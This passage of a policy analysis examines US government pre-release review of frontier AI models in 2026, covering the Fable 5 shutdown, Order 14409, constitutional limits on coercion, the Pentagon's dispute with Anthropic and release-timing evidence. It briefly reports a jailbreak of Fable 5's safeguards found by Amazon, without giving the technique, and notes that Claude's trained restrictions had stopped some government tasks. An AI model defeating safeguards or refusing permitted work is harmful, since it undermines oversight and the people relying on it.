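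The administration and Anthropic also disagreed about who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, report that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Other reports named SK Telecom, which denied any ties to China.

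According to the same *Post* report, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5. Amazon's finding therefore seems to have triggered a measure that some officials already wanted. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Sacks denied the order had anything to do with the Pentagon dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, however, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with Anthropic. All this may explain why officials were unwilling to accept Amodei's assurances, though it does not establish that they exaggerated the danger.

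### What the government had tested

The US government had tested Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic said that US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. CEPA, a think tank, also reports that both governments reviewed the model in advance.

It is less clear whether US officials approved the launch. A person close to the company told Freifeld and Shepardson that officials had approved it. Axios' source, also close to the company, made the weaker claim that Anthropic had told the government its plans several times and nobody had objected. The testers had no power to license a release, so "approval" may only have meant that they raised no objection.

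The testers found no universal jailbreak, and by 30 June nobody else had reported one either. Careful testers could still have missed what Amazon found, because they can try only some of the ways to phrase a request, and many more people start trying once a model is public. Pre-release tests can show that a jailbreak is hard to find without ruling one out.

The tests also didn't establish how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government should step in. Anthropic had said publicly that it expected minor ones, yet officials treated the first prominent report as an emergency. The decision also involved people outside the testing programme. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) notes that Bessent, who took Jassy's call, does not directly oversee AI testing.

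The framework under Order 14409 did not yet exist when this happened. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after Trump signed the order, so a 30-day review under the new procedure was impossible. The classified benchmark might not have prevented the dispute anyway, which was about how well Fable 5's safeguards stopped people from using its hacking abilities, not the abilities themselves.

### The terms for switching it back on

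Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts say no developer knows how to build such safeguards.

The eventual solution was narrower: a new classifier that Anthropic trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops that technique more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. It also interrupts harmless programming work more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards Fable 5 already had when Lutnick stopped it.

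The government restored access to Mythos 5 first, although that model had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed blocked, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Officials could vet each organisation on a list, but not every user of a product open to the public.

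Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. DW, the German broadcaster, lists three commitments that he said Anthropic had made in return:

- to look for security risks and deal with them before they cause harm
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick reserved the right to require licences again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman's Reuters report on the letter. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its other partners. On 1 September the company released an upgraded Fable 5.1 to the public and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

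The Atlantic Council notes that the two sides negotiated the settlement privately, without the public explanation in the Federal Register that accompanies many export restrictions. Other developers therefore could not tell what kind of jailbreak would lead the government to act against them. The Center for American Progress sees the controls as an implicit threat to any developer that later declines a government request.

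## Is the review voluntary in practice, and what is its legal footing?

No law requires a developer to submit a model for review under Order 14409, and the order sets no penalty for declining. But other parts of the government can restrict exports, cancel contracts or label a company a security risk, so a developer may hesitate to refuse. Critics therefore call the arrangement de facto licensing, meaning that developers in practice wait for government approval.

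### The argument that the review is really a licence

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, made this argument as soon as Trump signed the order. In *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 26 June 2026), he wrote that events had proved him right. The government had forced Fable 5 offline, and OpenAI was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies at the government's request.

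Ball also objects that nobody knows how to qualify for approval. He thinks even the administration doesn't know which safeguards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. If he is right, a developer is worse off than an ordinary licence applicant, who can read the requirements.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the White House's steps add up to a licensing system for frontier models, though he concedes that no single step created one. He says the White House now sets the standards for these models and decides who gets them early and when the public may have them, all without explicit authority from Congress.

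Conner's argument depends on developers' fear of punishment. OpenAI agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 two weeks after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, and he is certain that OpenAI had noticed. He adds that this administration has a record of punishing its opponents, which makes its requests more threatening. He finds it easy to imagine officials secretly demanding changes to a model's political content before release, though he gives no example.

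*Fable 6*, a July post on the forum LessWrong, similarly suggests that a release now probably needs sign-off from several officials, starting with those at Commerce and the Pentagon, any of whom could block it. Axios also describes such a system, calling the administration's case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy".

The Fable 5 case only partly supports the argument. Anthropic had let the government test the model before release, so officials were not punishing it for refusing a review. But officials say they imposed the controls after the company refused an informal request to withdraw the model. Another developer could reasonably conclude that refusing any informal request is risky.

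OpenAI's case is harder to interpret. The timing fits Conner's explanation, but OpenAI may also have shared the government's security concerns or wanted good relations with it.

### The case that developers can still refuse

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads the order as encouraging but not requiring developers to give access. The Congressional Research Service likewise concludes that the order stops short of formal licensing. In warning about gaps in coverage, the Service assumes that a major developer could decline in practice.

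The export controls on Anthropic and the request to OpenAI were also quite different. *Fables*, a Substack essay, calls the export controls far more heavy-handed and compares the request to a preview of the voluntary system in the order. Neither event is much evidence of how the finished framework works, since both happened more than a month before officials completed it. VandeHei's December report of rejected models would be stronger evidence if it named the models or its sources.

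Parts of the industry, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had indicated support for a voluntary system before Trump signed the order. The lobbying firm BGR Group called the framework "a workable starting point" but noted a general fear that it would later become mandatory.

OpenAI qualified its support when it restricted GPT-5.6, saying it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default" (quoted in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*). Even favourable statements from companies are weak evidence that they chose freely, because a company that feared retaliation would also have a reason to make them.

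A review that a developer enters freely could become less voluntary once it begins. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that officials might use the access period to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. For example, they could cooperate on a launch date only if the developer makes a change it never agreed to.

### Should the government vet models at all?

Some critics think a formal approval system would be a mistake even if Congress created it. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Lyons (2026) argued that AI models differ too much from medicines for the Food and Drug Administration to be a useful example. A drug's chemical properties are fixed, while a model's behaviour depends on a nearly endless range of inputs. Since developers can't predict every failure of their own models, he thinks a government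 certificate would give people a false sense of security.

Lyons also expects that approval would protect large companies from competition, because they can absorb the cost more easily than start-ups can. He would rely on companies' concern for their reputations and on lawsuits over any harm. He points out that Anthropic restricted Mythos without a government mandate.

His first objection is strong against certifying a model as safe. It is weaker against a narrow hacking test, because a test can show that a model has one dangerous ability even if it can't rule out other dangerous abilities. Lawsuits come after the damage, which in a large cyberattack could exceed what a developer can pay.

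Lyons wrote in early May, when officials were reportedly considering compulsory approval, so not all of his objections apply to the signed order. That month the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, distinguished more clearly between voluntary testing and coercion. It supported the voluntary testing CAISI already did but opposed giving officials coercive power, which it feared they would use to hold models "hostage for political concessions".

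Ball is not against government testing either. He and the law scholar Kevin Frazier proposed a voluntary system in which CAISI would "kick the tires" of new models. They discussed it with Alan Rozenshtein, another law scholar, in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026), an episode of the Scaling Laws podcast. The three also considered whether some form of licensing was inevitable.

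### What can a president order without Congress?

Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer (1952) is the leading case on why an executive order can't by itself bind private companies. President Harry Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to take over steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised the seizure.

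Order 14409 names no statute as the basis for its review, unlike the 2023 order on reporting. Its opening cites only the president's authority under the Constitution and federal law in general, which is enough to require agencies to design a voluntary programme.

A compulsory review would probably need a new law. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims power over matters of great economic or political importance. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that this doctrine, along with other principles of administrative law, would require Congress to legislate before an agency could approve or reject AI models. Rozenshtein and his guests also discussed the executive branch's lack of clear legal authority for compulsory vetting.

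The clause against licensing, 3(c), is a smaller concession than it may seem, because Trump probably couldn't have created a general licensing system by executive order.

Clause 5(c) rules out lawsuits to enforce the order itself, so a developer could not win a lawsuit simply by showing that officials had kept its model for 40 days instead of 30. It would have to rely on other law, such as the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn agency decisions that are unlawful or arbitrary.

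That Act generally covers only final agency actions, and a phone call asking for a short delay may not count as one. The Act's judicial review provisions also don't apply to decisions under the Export Control Reform Act, which makes export controls especially hard to challenge.

### When does a request become coercion?

Officials may try to persuade a company, but the First Amendment forbids them to suppress speech by threatening the people who publish it or do business with the speaker. The Supreme Court dealt with such informal threats in Bantam Books v. Sullivan in 1963. A Rhode Island commission had sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission thanked the distributor for cooperating and mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions. The distributor stopped selling the books, and a police officer visited after the notices to check what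 it had done.

The commission had no power to ban a book or punish anyone, and it claimed it was only giving advice. The Court looked at how the notices worked in practice and found a system of informal censorship, reasoning that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats".

In NRA v. Vullo, decided in 2024, the National Rifle Association sued Maria Vullo, who had regulated banks and insurers in New York. It alleged that she had offered to overlook unrelated violations at the insurer Lloyd's if the company stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that the allegations, if true, described unconstitutional coercion. The Court discussed four factors that lower courts use:

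- the official's wording and tone
- whether the official has regulatory authority over the company
- whether the company understood the message as a threat
- whether the official mentioned harmful consequences.

Suppose a Commerce Department official calls a developer and asks it to hold back a finished model for three weeks. A polite request that mentioned no consequences would help the government's case, but the department's power to impose export controls within hours, as it did in June, would hurt it. If the official brought up those controls during the call, the request would look much more like the offer Vullo allegedly made to Lloyd's.

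The same request from the NSA would be less threatening, because the agency has no power to block a release. A court might still find it threatening if the developer had good reason to think Commerce would act on the NSA's behalf.

A developer would also need to prove that the request caused the delay. MBHB's *Constitutional Collision*, a law firm analysis, explains that people who sue over government pressure on social media companies must show a clear causal link between the pressure and the content affected, and a substantial risk of future injury. OpenAI could probably have shown causation fairly easily, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the restricted launch "bad news" and said it was at the government's request. However, his message doesn't establish that OpenAI felt threatened.

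### Is releasing a model speech?

Bantam Books and Vullo protect speech, so a developer that relied on them would have to persuade a court that releasing a model counts as speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people write with it, but not its weights. They rely partly on a 1990s case about encryption software, in which judges distinguished source code, which people can read, from object code.

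If courts accept this view, a developer would have a weak case against a request to keep dangerous weights private. It would have a much stronger case against an official demand that a chatbot stop criticising the president, because that demand would target particular opinions.

Mark and Scher expect courts to allow even a compulsory approval system if it has suitable procedures. The Supreme Court described such procedures in Freedman v. Maryland, a 1965 film censorship case: a quick decision, prompt court review, and the burden of proof on the censor. No account of the AI framework mentions an appeal, and officials can make informal requests without any deadline. A licensing law with deadlines and appeals might therefore be easier to defend under the Constitution than an unofficial system that works the same way.

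### The power to choose suppliers

Besides export controls, which act quickly, the government can use its spending to put pressure on a developer. Agencies have wide discretion over what they buy, and some officials had wanted them to make review a condition of their contracts. A developer that sold nothing to the government could ignore such a condition, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that officials may also try to put pressure on a company's private customers.

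The dispute was about how the military could use Anthropic's models, not about pre-release review. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that in autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

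On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later noted that these measures contradicted each other, because the Act would have treated the company as essential to national security while the designation treated it as a threat.

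Anthropic refused. When Trump cut the company off from federal agencies on 27 February, Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two procurement statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts. In California, Lin heard the case about the older statute, which applies to military purchasing. She temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

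Lin found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. In its four-page justification, the Pentagon complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin cited Vullo in rejecting the government's argument that contract negotiations can't involve protected speech. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, she permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

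The second statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the Pentagon's use of it. They noted that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped the model from doing some tasks for government users. A disagreement over a current overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

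These judges rejected the free-speech claim. They concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

The courts may have disagreed partly because the statutes differ. The older one concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the 2018 Act covers manipulation by "any person". But the courts also viewed the facts differently. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce its usage limits on the Pentagon or see how the military used Claude. She also found that a much-cited refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve it.

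Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work for it, but block the wider ban. MeriTalk described a similar division in April, after the courts' interim rulings. The position may change again. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

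Anthropic argues that the September ruling leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct now count as a supply-chain risk and that contractors face more uncertainty.

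If the ruling stands, the Pentagon could try similar reasoning against a developer that declined a pre-release review, arguing that without early access it can't tell whether the model is reliable enough for military systems. That might justify excluding the model from those systems, but the 2018 Act would not let officials stop the developer from selling it to the public. Lin's reasoning would be most useful to a developer that officials had punished for criticising the review in public, because one that declined quietly would have less speech to base a claim on.

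### When would a developer agree to a review?

A simple model helps to separate the benefits of a review from the fear of refusing one. A developer that cares only about expected profit should submit its model if

D < q × L + B,

where D is the cost of the delay, q is the added chance of a government sanction after refusal, L is the loss that the sanction would cause and B is the value of taking part. The break-even value of q is (D − B) / L. Above it, submitting is the cheaper choice.

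Suppose, to use invented figures, that a 30-day delay costs $10 million a day, a sanction would cost $950 million and taking part brings no benefit. The full delay would cost $300 million, so the break-even q is 300 / 950, or about 32%. A developer would decline if it thought refusing raised its risk of a sanction by less than 32 percentage points.

If the review runs alongside the company's own tests, and those tests would have taken 20 of the 30 days anyway, the review adds only ten days, or $100 million, and the break-even q falls to about 11%. The table also gives results for a much larger loss.

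| Delay added by the review | Cost of delay | Break-even q if L is $950 million | Break-even q if L is $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $300 million | 32% | 10% |
| 10 days | $100 million | 11% | 3% |
| None | $0 | 0% | 0% |

The larger loss is plausible. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full supply-chain designation could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Some of the damage can happen before a court blocks a sanction. Lin did so within four weeks, but by then more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

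The value of q is harder to estimate, because submitting a model doesn't remove the risk of a sanction. The government tested Fable 5 and shut it off anyway. If the chance of a sanction is 25% after a refusal and 10% after a review, q is only 15 percentage points. With L at $950 million, avoiding that risk is worth about $143 million, which would justify a ten-day delay but not a thirty-day one. If testers are likely to find a problem that officials would otherwise miss, q could be negative.

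The value of taking part, B, can also be positive or negative. The Congressional Research Service says companies may benefit from closer cooperation on security, but warns that they may also face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and their own attempts to break it.

This suggests calling a review voluntary if the developer would still submit when q is zero. Suppose the delay costs $100 million. A developer that expects $120 million in benefits submits voluntarily. One that expects no benefits also submits if it fears a 15% added chance of losing $950 million, but only because of that threat. An outsider who knows only that both developers submitted their models can't tell which did so voluntarily.

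### Voluntary programmes in other industries

In a 1998 paper, the economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled a similar choice in pollution control. A regulator offers a company a voluntary agreement while a compulsory law remains possible. The company accepts if the agreement costs no more than the company expects the law to cost, allowing for the chance that the law never passes. A stronger threat of legislation therefore lets the regulator ask for more. If the threat is weak and the company has most of the bargaining power, the agreement may achieve little.

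Some evidence suggests that such threats work. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found in 2000 that toxic emissions fell faster in US states with more members of environmental groups, where companies had more reason to expect new rules. The study only compared states, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. The companies reached the second target a year early. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon found in 1999 that the programme had significantly reduced releases by chemical companies, and that some firms joined partly to avoid the costs of future regulation and legal claims.

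In 2006, however, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran excluded two ozone-depleting chemicals from the data, because a law was already phasing them out, and found that the programme had not reduced emissions in several important industries. Similarly, officials can't credit an AI review with a delay or restriction that the company would have chosen anyway.

Programmes with neither a threat nor inspections can do worse. The US chemical industry adopted a safety programme called Responsible Care in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster in India. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than comparable non-members. At the time, the programme had no outside checks and no real penalties for breaking its rules.

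Threats can also reduce cooperation. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel reported in 2010 that US factories that had promised to monitor their own compliance with clean-air law were more likely to keep the promise if regulators inspected them often, but less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. An AI developer that submits a model only to avoid a sanction might likewise submit it on time but volunteer little about its weaknesses.

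A new pollution law would affect every company in these industries, so each one is tempted to let the others do enough to prevent it. But the government has imposed export controls and the supply-chain designation on one AI company at a time, so a developer can rely less on its competitors' cooperation. Researchers could also check the pollution programmes' results against a public database of toxic releases, whereas the findings of pre-release AI reviews remain mostly secret.

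## Have government requests changed when models are released?

At least one government request has delayed a model's public release. OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June 2026, but the government asked it to start with a small group of companies, and everyone else waited until 9 July. For most of the major models released since August, the public doesn't know whether officials saw them first or whether a review changed the release date.

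### OpenAI promises to take part

Within three days of Trump signing Order 14409, OpenAI committed to joining the voluntary framework. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who leads the company's country-level operations, confirmed this, according to Quartz (2026). He said it was "quite right that democratic governments have a big role to play" in how people use AI. Dent (2026) reported the commitment on 5 June in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*.

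The promise changed less than that headline suggests, because OpenAI had already had a testing agreement with the Commerce Department since 2024. The law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had also submitted models to CAISI before the order. The new part was OpenAI's public agreement to follow a procedure nobody had written yet. Anthropic made a similar commitment at the end of June, but only as part of the deal that lifted the export controls on its models.

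### The GPT-5.6 preview

GPT-5.6 comes in three versions. Sol is the most powerful, Terra is cheaper, and Luna is the cheapest and fastest. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities before launch, and is starting with "a limited preview" at their request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the first users were about 20 companies.

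Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the customer list. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, describes a request for the government to approve access customer by customer. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, also write that the government had to clear customers, but OpenAI described the process to them as sharing names and getting feedback. In its own post, OpenAI says only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It is unclear whether officials could veto customers or had only asked who they were.

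CAISI tested the models over the following days, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Lutnick, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, took part in the review, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*. A source told Axios on Tuesday 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" (Axios, 8 July). Late that day, OpenAI announced a public launch for Thursday. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that the company widened the preview worldwide in the meantime.

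A White House official rejected the term "green light", telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model and to whom. This accurately describes the law, but it doesn't contradict OpenAI's account, because a company can change its launch date in response to a request it was legally free to refuse.

### How long was the delay?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the best evidence of what would have happened without the government's request. In a 26 June post quoted by the Center for American Progress, he wrote that the limited preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, so the public got it 13 days late. The reported green light came 11 days into that delay, two days before the launch.

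The first 20 or so companies had no delay, and OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that it expected to add more the following week. Some outsiders had used the model well before the preview. Pietro Schirano, who runs the design company MagicPath AI, wrote on release day that he had been testing it "for months", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

The government may not have caused all 13 days of the delay. OpenAI said that people would spend two more weeks trying to break the safeguards before launch, which would have meant launching around 10 July. If the company had always considered those tests necessary, it would have waited almost as long without any request. However, Altman's post suggests that it had been ready to launch without them, or to finish them afterwards.

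OpenAI also gave a second reason for going slowly in its announcement. It chose "a phased release" because the model's capabilities had jumped and benchmarks can't capture every way someone might use it. The company may have wanted some sort of staged launch anyway, but Altman plainly didn't want to start with 20 companies. A phased release can also start with paying subscribers or with a limit on the riskiest features.

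OpenAI's usual pace of releases is a poor guide to the length of the delay. The company released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, six weeks after GPT-5.4, according to Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*. It released GPT-5.6 to the public eleven weeks after GPT-5.5, and nine of those weeks had passed when the preview began. Assuming a six-week pace would attribute five weeks of delay to the government, including three from before the preview.

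The restriction also covered models that were probably not much more dangerous than ones already on sale. OpenAI described Terra's performance as competitive with GPT-5.5, which customers had been using for two months, yet it held back Terra and Luna along with Sol. Security may have been a reason, since OpenAI found strong improvements in all three models' hacking ability when it let them reason for longer. Treating the three as one release may also have been simpler. If a benchmark had scored each model separately, Terra or Luna might have launched on time.

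### A request made before the framework existed

The preview ended more than three weeks before officials finished the framework, so the GPT-5.6 case is evidence of what an informal request can do but doesn't test the finished procedure.

The finished procedure might not have prevented this delay either. The order does not limit the time between partners' access and public access, and all 13 days of the GPT-5.6 delay fell in that period. Officials could have had the model for the full 30 days before 26 June and asked for the same limited preview without breaching the order's terms.

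### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September and was the first major release known to have gone through a government review after August. Two days earlier, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level for hacking in the company's safety policy. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

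There was just enough time for a full review under the framework, which White House staff went through with companies on 4 August, thirty days before 3 September. Nobody has published the date when officials got access to Astra, so the review could have been much shorter.

Altman called it a "productive process", Axios reports in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He was being interviewed at a G20 meeting in North Carolina by Lutnick, whose department had restricted Anthropic in June, so it was a poor place to complain. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that the government had asked for no changes, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026).

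Altman also said the release had taken longer than he had hoped. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release "over the past several weeks" while it strengthened and tested protections. If the government's review ran during those weeks, it may not have delayed the release any further.

OpenAI made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 at officials' request in July and apparently none to Astra. This doesn't necessarily mean the framework made reviews lighter, because OpenAI may have learned in July what officials wanted and done it before they asked. The company also had its own reasons to be stricter with Astra, which was considerably better at hacking.

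OpenAI again released the model in stages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra went first to organisations in Daybreak, the company's access programme for selected users, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were due to get it over the following days. The model would not perform the most advanced hacking tasks for either group. OpenAI planned to relax these restrictions for Daybreak users over the following weeks, so defenders had to wait for the model's full abilities.

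### Major US releases since August

The table lists major US models released from September to early December 2026, and one that OpenAI held back. The details of GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI. The other dates come from company announcements, including Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Where an entry is "Unknown", the developer may still have described government testing in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies it. The entry doesn't mean that the developer refused a review.

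| Model | Government access before release | Limited preview | General availability | Stated reason for any limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Unknown | Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners | Fable 5.1 on 1 September | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Yes, in a voluntary review | 3 September, for Daybreak organisations | Planned for the following days; exact date unknown | Hacking ability |
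| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown | Held back in late September | OpenAI's own safety concerns |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | Unknown | Unknown | Introduced 12 October; terms of access unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Unknown | Selected users, as of 28 October | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Unknown | Unknown | Fable 5.2 public in November; Mythos 5.2 unknown | Unknown |
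| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown | Mid-November | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | Unknown | Unknown | Released 18 November; terms of access unknown | Unknown |

GPT-6 Astra is the only model in this table with a confirmed government review, so the table can't be used to calculate an average delay. Some of the other models were probably reviewed too, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have testing agreements with CAISI. These agreements don't show which models the developers submitted or when. Meta attended the August meeting about the framework but isn't among the five developers with publicly announced agreements, so it is less clear whether its models were reviewed.

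The table would also miss any model that officials had stopped completely, because a count based on launch dates leaves out models that never launched. VandeHei's unsourced report in December said the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. If that is true, those delays were much longer than GPT-5.6's, and the table might omit them.

### Four Google models in seven weeks

Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At first sight, this pace suggests that the models did not go through long government reviews.

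Google's four releases over 49 days were about 16 days apart on average. If testers reviewed one Google model at a time and started each review only after the previous launch, they could have spent at most about 16 days on average on each of the last three. Four consecutive 30-day reviews would have taken 120 days.

But reviews can overlap. If officials had received each model 30 days before its launch, they would usually have had two Google models at once. Google could still have launched a model every 16 days by finishing each one a month earlier than it otherwise would have. The pace of releases is therefore consistent with short reviews, parallel reviews or no reviews. Google may also have judged, or learned by asking officials, that some of the four models fell below the hacking threshold.

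Carbon's limited access on 28 October is equally ambiguous. Google may have restricted the model because officials asked, because it was still testing the safeguards, or because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone.

### Developers' own reasons for waiting

Developers often delay or stage a release without any government request, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. In late September, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned successor to the model it had launched that month. The company said Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers.

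OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. If customers waited for that model instead of GPT-6.1, they waited nearly four times as long as they had for GPT-5.6. Someone who saw only the dates might have blamed the government for this gap too.

A lack of capacity can also limit a release. In its June announcement, OpenAI said a much faster version of GPT-5.6 Sol, running on Cerebras chips, would go to selected customers first while OpenAI added capacity. The post therefore announced two restrictions, only one of which the government had requested. Outsiders would have trouble telling them apart without OpenAI's explanation.

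Developers also have commercial reasons to limit a model's release at first. A developer can find out from early customers whether its filters interrupt ordinary work, and fix the worst problems before millions of people encounter them. OpenAI said this was one purpose of the GPT-5.6 preview. A company might also announce a model early to take attention from a competitor, even if it can't yet sell the model widely.

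The government may still have influenced some of these decisions. A developer that remembers how the Commerce Department shut off Fable 5 might hold a model back before the government asks. It could then truthfully cite safety in its announcement without mentioning that it also feared a sanction. No public evidence shows that this happened with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### How to measure the government's effect

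The effect of a review on release timing is the difference between the actual launch date and the date the developer would have chosen without the review. Outsiders almost never learn the second date. Altman publicly gave one for GPT-5.6, but he was explaining bad news to customers, and OpenAI had a reason to appear ready.

Better evidence would come from four dates recorded for each model:

- the launch date the developer planned before officials saw the model
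- the day officials got access
- the day the developer's own tests finished
- the day officials gave their response.

The review probably delayed the release only if officials responded after the developer had finished its own tests, or if the developer then had to make changes. A response ten days after the tests finished could have added up to ten days.

Researchers would also need a comparison group, because planned launches slip for many reasons and the strongest models may slip the most. Suppose that, since the framework began, reviewed models have launched 20 days late on average and weaker, unreviewed models from the same companies 12 days late. The difference is eight days. But suppose the strongest models had also been later before the framework existed, by 15 days compared with 10. Five of the eight days would then be the usual difference between strong and weak models, and the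 estimated effect of the review would be three days. (All these figures are invented.)

This method assumes that nothing else changed for the strongest models at the same time, but in 2026 those models also became much better at hacking and developers tightened their own rules. A more precise comparison would use models just above and just below the NSA's threshold, which should be similar except for whether the order covers them. Only people who know the classified scores could make this comparison, and there are so few frontier models a year that even they would have to wait some time for a reliable answer.

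Comparing countries wouldn't help much, because a company that holds back a launch in America will often hold it back everywhere. Constantin notes that the European Union has no review of its own before release, since the European Commission's powers to evaluate a model begin once it is on the market. Europeans still had to wait for GPT-5.6.

### Does delay help Chinese rivals?

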